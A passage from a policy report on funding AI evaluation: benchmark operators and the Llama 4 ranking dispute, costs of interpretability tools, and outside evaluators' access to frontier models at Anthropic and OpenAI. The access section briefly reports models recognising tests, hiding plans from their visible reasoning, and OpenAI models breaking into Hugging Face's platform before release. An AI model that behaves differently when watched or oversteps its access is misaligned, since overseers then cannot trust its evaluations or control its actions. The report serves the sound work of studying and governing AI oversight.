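| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation | Donors |
| Arena | LMArena, a company | Investors and customers, including AI developers |

The first three are software that anyone may copy, so others could maintain them if the current maintainer stopped. Volunteers rescued the data from Papers with Code, but nobody outside the ARC Prize Foundation could rescue its secret, held-out games if it ran out of money. An operator with held-out items therefore needs steadier funding than a software project does, or an agreement that another institution will take over the items.

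In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways to develop evaluations: governments can develop them, work with contractors, or give grants to third parties, or AI companies can develop them. They want a market with many kinds of evaluator, supported by public tools and accreditation. LMArena, the best-known evaluator to have tried the market, had difficult first months as a company.

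The site began as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rank the models. Because visitors bring new questions every day, nobody has to pay for test questions, and there is no fixed set to leak.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high position in LMArena's ranking that a different version of the model had earned. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to please voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the public version to the ranking and changed its rules.

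Later that month, as the project was turning into a company, a group of researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, just by chance. New votes after the release would correct that error, but not the advantage a developer gains by choosing the version whose style voters happen to like, such as one that uses more bullet points.

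LMArena replied that every developer was free to submit as many versions as it liked, so those that submitted fewer were not treated unfairly. The critics had a stake too. Willison pointed out that, by their own disclosure, some of them had entered models from Cohere, a smaller competitor. Still, LMArena's reply does not address the problem for readers who take the ranking as a measure of quality. The simplest remedy is to publish how many versions each developer tried.

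In May 2025 the company raised $100 million, and it later began selling evaluations to AI developers. It no longer has BAILII's difficulty in finding donors, but it now depends partly on the companies it ranks.

### The argument for public money

Esposito and Zhang think that governments should pay for suites as they pay for other scientific measurement. Their case starts from wear. They treat a published score as a model's true quality plus some bias and noise, and the variance of the noise is:

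σ² ÷ B²

Here σ² is a constant and B is the validity of the suite, meaning how well its items distinguish the leading models. If B halves, the typical error doubles, even with no mistakes in the scoring. An item adds most to B when it is about as hard as the best models can manage, and adds less as developers become familiar with it.

Each year the suite loses part of its validity and regains some from new items. If it loses 60% a year, the operator has to replace that much just to keep validity constant. Esposito and Zhang add that the new items have to be harder than the old ones and that few experts can write them, so the cost of each item rises at an increasing rate. This makes private producers' underinvestment worse.

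The equations make the argument precise, but most of the conclusions follow from the model's assumptions. The evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals whom the company micro1 hired for AI training and evaluation. They earned 15% to 25% more per hour on average than in their main jobs, and those with the rarest skills and hardest tasks earned 35% to 50% more. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to Tech Policy Press, and the company would presumably gain if governments spent more on expert-written tests.

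The pay figures compare different tasks, not the same kind of task over several years, so they show that experts charge more for difficult work but not that the price of a useful item has risen as models have improved. ARC-AGI-3 also fits the theory poorly. Every model failed its games in March, yet members of the public could solve them, so a hard item does not always need an elite expert to write or check it. Esposito and Zhang could fairly answer that those games lasted six months, and that tasks easy for people and hard for AI may be running out.

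The public-good argument also has a gap, because an operator can keep secret test items from people who don't pay and so could charge developers for each test. It cannot easily charge for the published scores, which a hospital or a legislator can read for free. If the operator depends on developers' fees, it will tend to run the tests that developers want. The case for public money is strongest where the main beneficiaries will never buy a test, as with safety results, and weaker for a ranking of coding assistants, which software companies might well pay for.

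A government that accepts this could fund an independent operator by grant or impose a levy, rather than run an institute itself. The CVE list nearly lost its funding in 2025, which is a reason to have more than one funder. Esposito and Zhang say nobody has yet measured the share of the benefit that private producers capture. Until somebody does, funders can conclude from the theory that private spending is too low, but not how much to add.

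### A yearly budget

A budget gives a better idea of the amount. The quantities and prices below are assumptions for a medium-sized suite:

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| New items | 1,200 at $500 | $600,000 |
| Model runs | 80 at $5,000 | $400,000 |
| Staff | 6 at $200,000, including overheads | $1,200,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,200,000** |

The price per item matches the smaller prize for Humanity's Last Exam. The price per run is much less certain. In the EarlyEval figures, one run through an agent suite cost at most $2,270. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on one run of GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting and up to $49,791 per run at other settings. Running the model in twelve configurations cost about $358,500 in total.

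Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Total per year |
|---|---|
| Each run costs $2,270 | $1.98 million |
| Item writers cost 50% more | $2.5 million |
| Items last half as long, so the suite needs 2,400 a year | $2.8 million |
| Each run costs $26,098 | $3.89 million |

Even the highest pay premium in micro1's data would therefore raise the total by only 14%. Halving the items' lifetime would raise it by 27%, and probably more, because the same six people would have to check twice as many. Each new ARC suite has lasted less than half as long as the one before, so a funder should treat the $2.8 million as a likely cost, not a worst case.

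The cost of runs matters most, but the operator has more control over it. At ARC Prize's prices, testing one model at the highest setting on both the standard and the adapted setup costs $43,430, so the $400,000 set aside for runs would cover nine models. Nine is enough for most purposes if the operator chooses the models people use and asks the developers of other models to pay for their own runs on the same secret items.

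## Maintaining interpretability software and the computers it needs

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of AI models, depend on free software that a few people maintain and on computers that most universities cannot afford. An institution supporting this work has to budget for each separately, because they become expensive for different reasons.

### One experiment from start to finish

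Suppose a researcher wants to know what happens inside a model when it says something false.

1. She downloads a model whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Its 8 billion weights take up about 16 GB at two bytes each, so they fit on one good graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models.
2. She feeds it a few hundred true and false statements and records its activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes on the way to an answer. This model has 32 layers, and each layer passes on 4,096 numbers for every word or piece of a word.
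3. She averages the activations for the true statements, does the same for the false ones, and subtracts. The positions with the largest differences are her candidates.
4. She runs the model again, changes the numbers at those positions partway through, and checks whether the answer changes.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the last step on this same model. A twelve-line program gives the model the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons (individual positions) in one of the middle layers to 10. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

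One prompt is enough to show how the software works, but it does not prove that those three neurons represent falsehood. The researcher would have to try many other prompts, and set other neurons to 10 to check that they don't have the same effect.

Single neurons are awkward to study because each tends to take part in several unrelated computations. Many researchers therefore train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder to separate them. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains the method. If x is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder turns it into a much longer list h, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

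h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + β × (sum of the entries in h)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large totals in h, so most entries are zero for any given text, and β sets the balance between the two. The nonzero entries often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone, and researchers call them features. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had Anthropic's Claude label each feature from examples of text that activated it.

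To test a feature, the researcher changes its entry in h, rebuilds the activations, adds back whatever the autoencoder did not capture, and runs the rest of the model. Goodfire found that some features reliably changed the model's behaviour while others that looked very similar did almost nothing, so a feature's label is only a hypothesis about what it does. Suppressing a behaviour often required changing several features at once.

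### The tools and the people behind them

| Tool | What it does | Who maintains it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Records and alters activations | One main maintainer and outside contributors | Donors, in 2025 |
| NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) | The same, on the user's computers or on NDIF's | A team at Northeastern University in Boston | The NSF |
| SAELens | Trains and runs sparse autoencoders | Mainly David Chanin, at the research group Decode | Donors |
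| Neuronpedia | Lets people browse features and alter models in a web browser | Johnny Lin and colleagues, also at Decode | Foundations, other donors and Anthropic |
| Gemma Scope | Supplies ready-made features for Google's Gemma models | Google DeepMind | Google |

TransformerLens has the widest gap between use and funding. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked on the donation site Manifund for $10,000 to work on it for two months, plus $3,000 for an assistant. Raising $30,000 in total would have paid for the rest of the year. One supporter pointed out that more than 500 public code repositories depended on the library, including some from METR and Meta. At Meyer's rate, a full year of his work would have cost $60,000, or about $120 for each of those repositories.

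Meyer did get his funding. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens and has since led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, paid for the first two months. According to Manifund, Nanda also fully funded a request for SAELens. Two tools with different maintainers therefore relied on the same donor, which a funder would miss by counting each tool's sources of income separately. Meyer later stepped back, and Jonah Larson took over in February 2026.

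Neuronpedia has more supporters, and lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic among them. It is also easier to rescue than most websites, because Lin spent two months preparing its code for release and then published the code and more than 4 terabytes of data. Lin (2025) says in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that his team's engineering time had become the main limit on its work with researchers, who could now write some of the code themselves. He still expected his team to write most of it in the near term.

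Google DeepMind has contributed Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders. Training autoencoders for a whole family of models takes a lot of computing, which few universities would pay for. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the set covers ten versions of the Gemma 3 model, and that Neuronpedia was preparing pages for more than 64 million of its features in January 2026. The files will remain useful even if Google loses interest, but only while people want to study Gemma 3.

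A service that runs on a company's computers can disappear much faster. Goodfire released a public tool for altering Llama 3 in September 2024 and had withdrawn it by February 2026, though features it published for a larger Llama model are still on Neuronpedia. For work they may need to repeat, evaluators should use a tool they can download, even if a hosted one is more convenient.

### One grant and one machine

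NDIF lets researchers send experiments to large models that are already running on its computers. Many people share each model, and an experiment may need it for only a fraction of a second, so nobody has to load a private copy. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models as large as Llama-3.1-405B, which has about fifty times as many weights as the model in the example above.

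The NSF announced a $9 million grant for the project over four years, from May 2024 to April 2028, an average of $2.25 million a year. The agency pays in instalments and had committed $6.19 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* records another $1.1 million from Open Philanthropy for research by David Bau, NDIF's director, but for two years from May 2024.

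NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that the NSF also funds. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency agreed to spend $35 million over five years to continue a wider programme of shared AI computing. NDIF lists that programme among its supporters too. NDIF's staff, its current computers and their most likely replacement therefore all depend on an agency whose budget the administration has tried to cut by more than half.

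Anyone may copy NNsight, but NDIF's *The Fabric* says that the computers are only for educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator. The Kenyan researchers who wrote test tasks for other countries to run would need an American partner here as well.

### What happened when other open software ran short of money

The best-known warning comes from OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years. The program failed to check the length of a message, so an attacker could ask for more data than they had sent and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Roughly half a million secure websites were vulnerable.

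OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time. Steve Marquess, who handled its finances, wrote that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and got most of its income from consulting contracts. He thought it needed at least six full-time people. Some of the world's richest companies used the software, but each could assume that someone else was maintaining it.

After Heartbleed they paid. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund at the Linux Foundation:

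13 × $100,000 × 3 = $3.9 million

The fund supported several neglected projects and paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. James Walden, a computer scientist, found in a 2020 study that by the end of 2016 monthly changes to OpenSSL's code had tripled, the code had become simpler, and the developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Walden warns against treating the 91 vulnerabilities as a sign of decline, since a project may report few flaws because its developers aren't looking for them.

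The money probably caused much of this improvement, but not all of it. Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL much unpaid attention from security researchers, and Walden had no similar unfunded project to compare it with. The Linux Foundation replaced the fund with a broader security programme in 2020.

A bug in interpretability software is unlikely to cause a public emergency as Heartbleed did. If a tool records the wrong activations, a researcher publishes a mistaken result, and it may be years before anyone repeats the experiment with different software. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, reports that when Neuronpedia checked its new software against other interpretability programs on more than 50 models, it found several incorrect outputs in the others and helped to fix them. Funders should routinely pay for comparisons like this one, without waiting for an emergency to prompt them.

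Volunteers can write software together without forming a company or charity, but then they have no shared bank account and cannot sign a grant agreement as a group. Since 2012 the American charity NumFOCUS has received donations and handled contracts and accounts for scientific software projects, keeping a percentage as its fee. These projects include NumPy, on which much of scientific computing in Python depends.

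Small interpretability projects could avoid some paperwork by joining an organisation like NumFOCUS, but they would still have to find their own funders. NumPy got its first grant in 2017, more than a decade after its first release. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave $645,020 over two years to the University of California, Berkeley, which hired the developers.

Germany has gone further by paying for maintenance with public money. The Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as a government fund, had committed more than €20 million to about 60 open projects by the end of 2024, an average of roughly €330,000 each. One of the larger contracts gave €1 million to GNOME, a free desktop for Linux computers. The agency usually pays for agreed pieces of work, such as removing old code or improving security tests. It has since added a fellowship that pays individual maintainers, which is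 closer to core funding.

The agency is still young, and nobody seems to have studied its results as Walden studied OpenSSL's. But it shows that a government can pay to maintain software it does not own, without waiting for a disaster.

### What the legal institutes lent one another

When AustLII helped new legal information institutes open in 2000 and 2001, it gave them its search engine and its programs for inserting links, according to Greenleaf and colleagues. It also kept the first South African and New Zealand databases on its own servers until those institutes could manage alone. AustLII, Lexum and SAFLII also provided training and sometimes lent staff, according to Lexum's handbook.

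This help made it much easier to start an institute, but did not ensure that it would keep running well. Hong Kong's did well. After its launch, a manager and a programmer ran the site, and they were adapting AustLII's search engine to Chinese. Readers in Malawi had better access when South Africans were gathering the judgments than after the project moved to local hosting, when it struggled to publish new judgments on time. A Malawian judge told the researchers that there had been too little consultation with the courts. He was only one interviewee, but his account doesn't suggest that the software was to blame.

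The handbook advises partners to agree from the start on how the arrangement will develop. If an evaluation institute borrows engineers from NDIF, the agreement could include a test of whether the institute's own staff can maintain the software as well as use it. Before the engineers leave, the staff would have to get a newly released model working in the software without help.

### Three costs that behave differently

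The first cost is maintaining the code, which means fixing bugs, answering questions and keeping up with changes in other software. One competent person can do this for a tool the size of TransformerLens, as Meyer and Larson have shown, although two would be safer.

The second cost is adapting the tool to new models. Developers arrange the layers of their models differently, so a program that looks for activations in one place may find something else there in the next model. Before version 3.0, TransformerLens handled these differences by rewriting each design in its own code. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding models the "single biggest pain point" of the earlier versions, and says that any difference from the original model was a potential source of bugs. Version 3.0 leaves the model's original code unchanged and adds an adapter, a short piece of software that specifies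 where each part is. It supported 48 designs when it was released in April 2026, while version 2.0 had started with about two dozen model families.

Volunteers are very useful for both kinds of work, because one person can write an adapter in her spare time and everyone can then use it. AI is also reducing the effort required. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft new adapters, and Lin's team used AI to help write Neuronpedia's new software.

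The third cost is computers, and here the minimum comes from multiplication. A model's weights have to fit in memory before anyone can run it at a reasonable speed. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3.1-405B needs:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

NCSA's *Delta* describes machines with eight GPUs of 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in all. The model fits on one of these machines, with some room left for activations. NDIF has one such machine, plus six others with smaller GPUs. A model with a trillion weights would need 2,000 GB, so it would take two of the large machines.

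Suppose that each GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, an assumption that a founder should replace with a current quotation. One machine running all year would cost:

8 × $3 × 8,760 hours = $210,240

The trillion-weight model would therefore cost about $420,000 a year, seven times what Meyer requested for a year's work on TransformerLens. Storage needs grow as well. Recording the activations from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces about 262 KB for each word or piece of a word, so a million words or pieces take up about 262 GB.

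A volunteer can't write an adapter that fits a 2,000 GB model into 1,128 GB of memory. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would halve the memory needed, but it would also slightly change the model the researcher is studying. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each word, which saves arithmetic, but all the weights must still be available. Volunteers could pool their computers over the internet, as the Petals project allows, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this is slow because the activations must travel from one computer to the next and back to the researcher.

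Better software gets more work out of each machine. Lin reports that Neuronpedia's new program runs one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at more than 40 times the throughput of a standard library. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to record and alter activations at normal speed in models of up to 70 billion weights spread over several GPUs. The paper exaggerates in calling such work "effectively not possible" with earlier methods, since NDIF was already serving a model almost six times that size. Gains like these let more people share a machine or shorten one person's wait, but they don't reduce the memory needed to serve even one user.

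Sharing and timing are better ways to save. If twenty groups use one copy of a model, each bears a twentieth of the cost. An institution could also rent the two large machines for four weeks every quarter and ask researchers to prepare their experiments on small models beforehand:

16 GPUs × $3 × 672 hours × 4 = $129,024

That is less than a third of the cost of running them all year. This arrangement would suit planned studies but be of little use to an evaluator who has to examine a new model the week it comes out.

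### Whether open models are a good enough stand-in

A sceptic might say that all this money would be spent studying the wrong models. Legislators worry most about the systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private, and a discovery about Llama may not be true of them. The three neurons in the "lie" demonstration, for example, have no counterparts with the same numbers in Claude. Private models have also gone through different training, including safety training that may change the behaviour outsiders want to understand.

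Researchers have made this worse by studying models much weaker than the best open ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring under 40% on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing would score 25%. Better open models were available, so they suspect that engineering difficulties and a shortage of computers were partly responsible. That was in 2024, and Neuronpedia now offers far stronger models, but small ones remain the cheapest to study.

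Defenders of open tools can fairly reply that the methods carry over even when the findings don't. Anthropic's circuit tracing technique produces a graph of the features that led a model to its answer. Neuronpedia's viewer displays these graphs for Google's open Gemma-2-2b and Anthropic's private Claude Haiku 3.5. Outsiders can make new graphs for Gemma, but for Claude they can only see the ones Anthropic published. If a company let evaluators examine a private model's activations, the evaluators would already have software they had tested and staff who knew how to use it. Meyer's proposal mentioned this use, since the redesigned TransformerLens can load models that are not on any public site.

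Open models are also worth examining for their own sake. The best are only some months behind private models, and hospitals and companies can run open models without asking the developer's permission or telling anyone.

Researchers could measure how far findings carry over from open models to private ones. They could test, for instance, whether suppressing a "this is a test" feature makes unsafe answers more common in six open models from different developers, then publish a prediction for a private model before its developer runs the experiment. Without such results, an evaluator who finds a dangerous pattern in Llama has good reason to ask Anthropic or OpenAI to look for it in their models, but should not tell the public that those models have it.

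## Obtaining access to models from the companies that own them

An outside evaluator needs the company's consent, or a law that allows access without it, to examine a private model herself. The kind of access she gets limits what she can conclude.

### What each level of access can establish

| Level | What an evaluator can establish | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | That a fault exists in the released product | That a fault she did not find is absent |
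| Use without safeguards | What the model can do if its filters fail | How often the filters fail |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model writes that it suspects a test, or plans something it leaves out of its answer | Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Whether a little training brings out an ability the model did not show | Whether anyone is likely to do this |
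| Activations or weights | Whether suppressing a "this is a test" pattern changes the model's behaviour | How the model came to have the pattern |
| Records of training and internal use | What earlier versions did and how staff responded | Anything that nobody recorded |

Public use can prove that a model has a fault, but it is poor at proving that it has none. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 requests for help with a crime, and the model refuses them all. If it actually complied 1% of the time, it would still have this chance of passing:

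0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If customers then sent it 100,000 such requests, it would help with about 1,000 of them.

An evaluation that finds no dangerous capabilities is more convincing when the evaluator has more access than customers do. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older post, suggests giving evaluators a version of the model without safety filters or harmlessness training, and ideally letting them fine-tune it. If they still can't get dangerous help from it, ordinary users probably can't either. Testing what someone could do with stolen weights requires deeper access, because a thief could remove the safeguards and retrain the model without time pressure.

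Evaluators also need deeper access because models can recognise tests, according to Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception. If a model writes in its visible reasoning that it suspects a test, evaluators can catch this by reading it, but otherwise they need access to the model's activations.

Tests of finished models miss some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's platform long before release, so tests of the final version could not have caught the problem. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them. The danger depends partly on whether the company monitors every use and how staff respond to alarms, which outsiders can learn only from records and conversations. Apollo stood to gain from arguing for embedded evaluators because it was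 preparing to offer this sort of evaluation, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators often have limited access, limited information and little time. Evaluators do not always need more access. Someone testing a model's answers about drug doses, for example, can do most of the work through an ordinary customer account. An institution should write down the claim it wants to check and ask for the lowest level of access that would let it disprove the claim if it is wrong.

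### Agreements, credits and protection from lawsuits

Outsiders mostly get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. METR (2026) describes assessing Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, without pay. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days to query the model with its reasoning visible. Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, but readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

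METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses other compromises. METR gave the companies in this pilot a "silent exit option" and removed some interesting supporting details without a note to readers. METR says its need for good working relationships with companies affected the design. Because companies could leave quietly, readers cannot know whether the ones that stayed were typical or had the least to hide.

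Agreements of this kind have still produced useful criticism. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. Using nonpublic material, METR found that the survey was weak evidence and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

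Research credits are simpler. A developer gives researchers a set amount of free use of its released models, and nobody has to negotiate over secrets. But the developer chooses who gets the credits and when they expire, and the credits cover only what a paying customer could buy. Adan and colleagues also point out that researchers who depend on a company may avoid findings that could lead to them losing access, even if nobody asks them to.

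A researcher can test a public model without an agreement, but she may lose her account or receive a legal threat. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues called for a safe harbour, meaning a commitment not to punish people for testing in good faith. It would place little burden on developers and would help researchers whom no company would think of inviting. But it would not give them more access than customers already have.

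Government institutes can work with classified information, which makes them better suited to testing whether a model can attack a power grid. In June 2026 an American executive order, EO 14409, set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. If a model crosses the assessment's threshold, the government asks participating developers to give it access up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria. Even with those changes, the public would be unable to check a classified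 result.

### What Europe, California and New York require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter has two main provisions on outside evaluation.

Before release, signatories must get qualified independent evaluators to test the model for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. Signatories can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators.

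After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. This access includes the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. Signatories may normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

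This is the closest thing to a safe harbour in any of the three texts. However, the code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice, so a developer and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about whether it includes fine-tuning or training records. The AI Act itself is firmer, since it lets the European Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help and request access to the source code.

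California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires much less. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its mitigations. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it can comply by stating that none were.

If the developer redacts these documents to protect trade secrets or security, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

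Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, requires developers to describe their use of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. The founder of an evaluation institute in either state therefore has no legal right to access companies' models, but she can use the published frameworks to compare what companies promise with what they offer her. Illinois goes further by requiring yearly audits from 2028.

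### The letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside them. On September 18 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations replied with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They asked all frontier companies to embed evaluators, on five conditions:

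1. **Independence.** The evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company admits more than one organisation and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
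4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies don't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding survives such conclusions.
5. **Employee-level access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and rooms as senior staff who do comparable work, and talk to employees one to one.

Some signatories had a stake in this because they run organisations that could get the work. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, heads Transluce, which OpenAI chose two months later. But the letter also says embedding should add to wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

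The companies' later arrangements meet some of the conditions:

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR took no payment, apart from free use of models | Apollo writes its own reports, but Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several viewpoints | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Limited redaction | Anthropic could redact anything non-public in METR's assessment | OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not because it is unflattering |
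| Employee-level access | "Employee-like" for METR, with limits | Selected models, records and staff |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the new access for METR on October 15. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition.

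OpenAI signed its agreements on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

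This attestation rule has some merit, since it prevents one engineer's mistaken recollection from becoming a published finding. But an employee who knows something embarrassing cannot get it into the report alone. A lot will depend on how often OpenAI declines and whether Apollo counts the refusals.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best available example of an outsider working inside a frontier developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That is roughly 28 person-weeks of work.

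They studied internal test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power, headcount and AI use, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

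METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On METR's main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

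METR also tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the last year produced an extra year's worth of progress, with about 0.8 years of it due to AI and 0.2 due to other causes. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public cannot check it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR published its broadest conclusions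 about risk without restriction.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. A company that explained a faster way to train models would help its rivals, and faster rivals are part of what worries people about AI. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding nearly any evidence of acceleration, including evidence that embarrasses the company. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert with the same documents might have reached a different number.

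The redactions illustrate the Brookings headline's point that access is not evidence. METR had access, but the public received METR's judgment and only a fraction of the material behind it.

Anthropic defends this division of labour by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is yet much for an auditor to verify. Companies don't make standardised claims about losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled method of measuring the danger. An accountant checking a company's books in private can apply established rules, but an AI evaluator has to exercise judgment, which other researchers cannot improve on without seeing the same evidence.

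The public learned something from METR that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's public risk report in August said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

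In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from employees, who may worry about the consequences of talking. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

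OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

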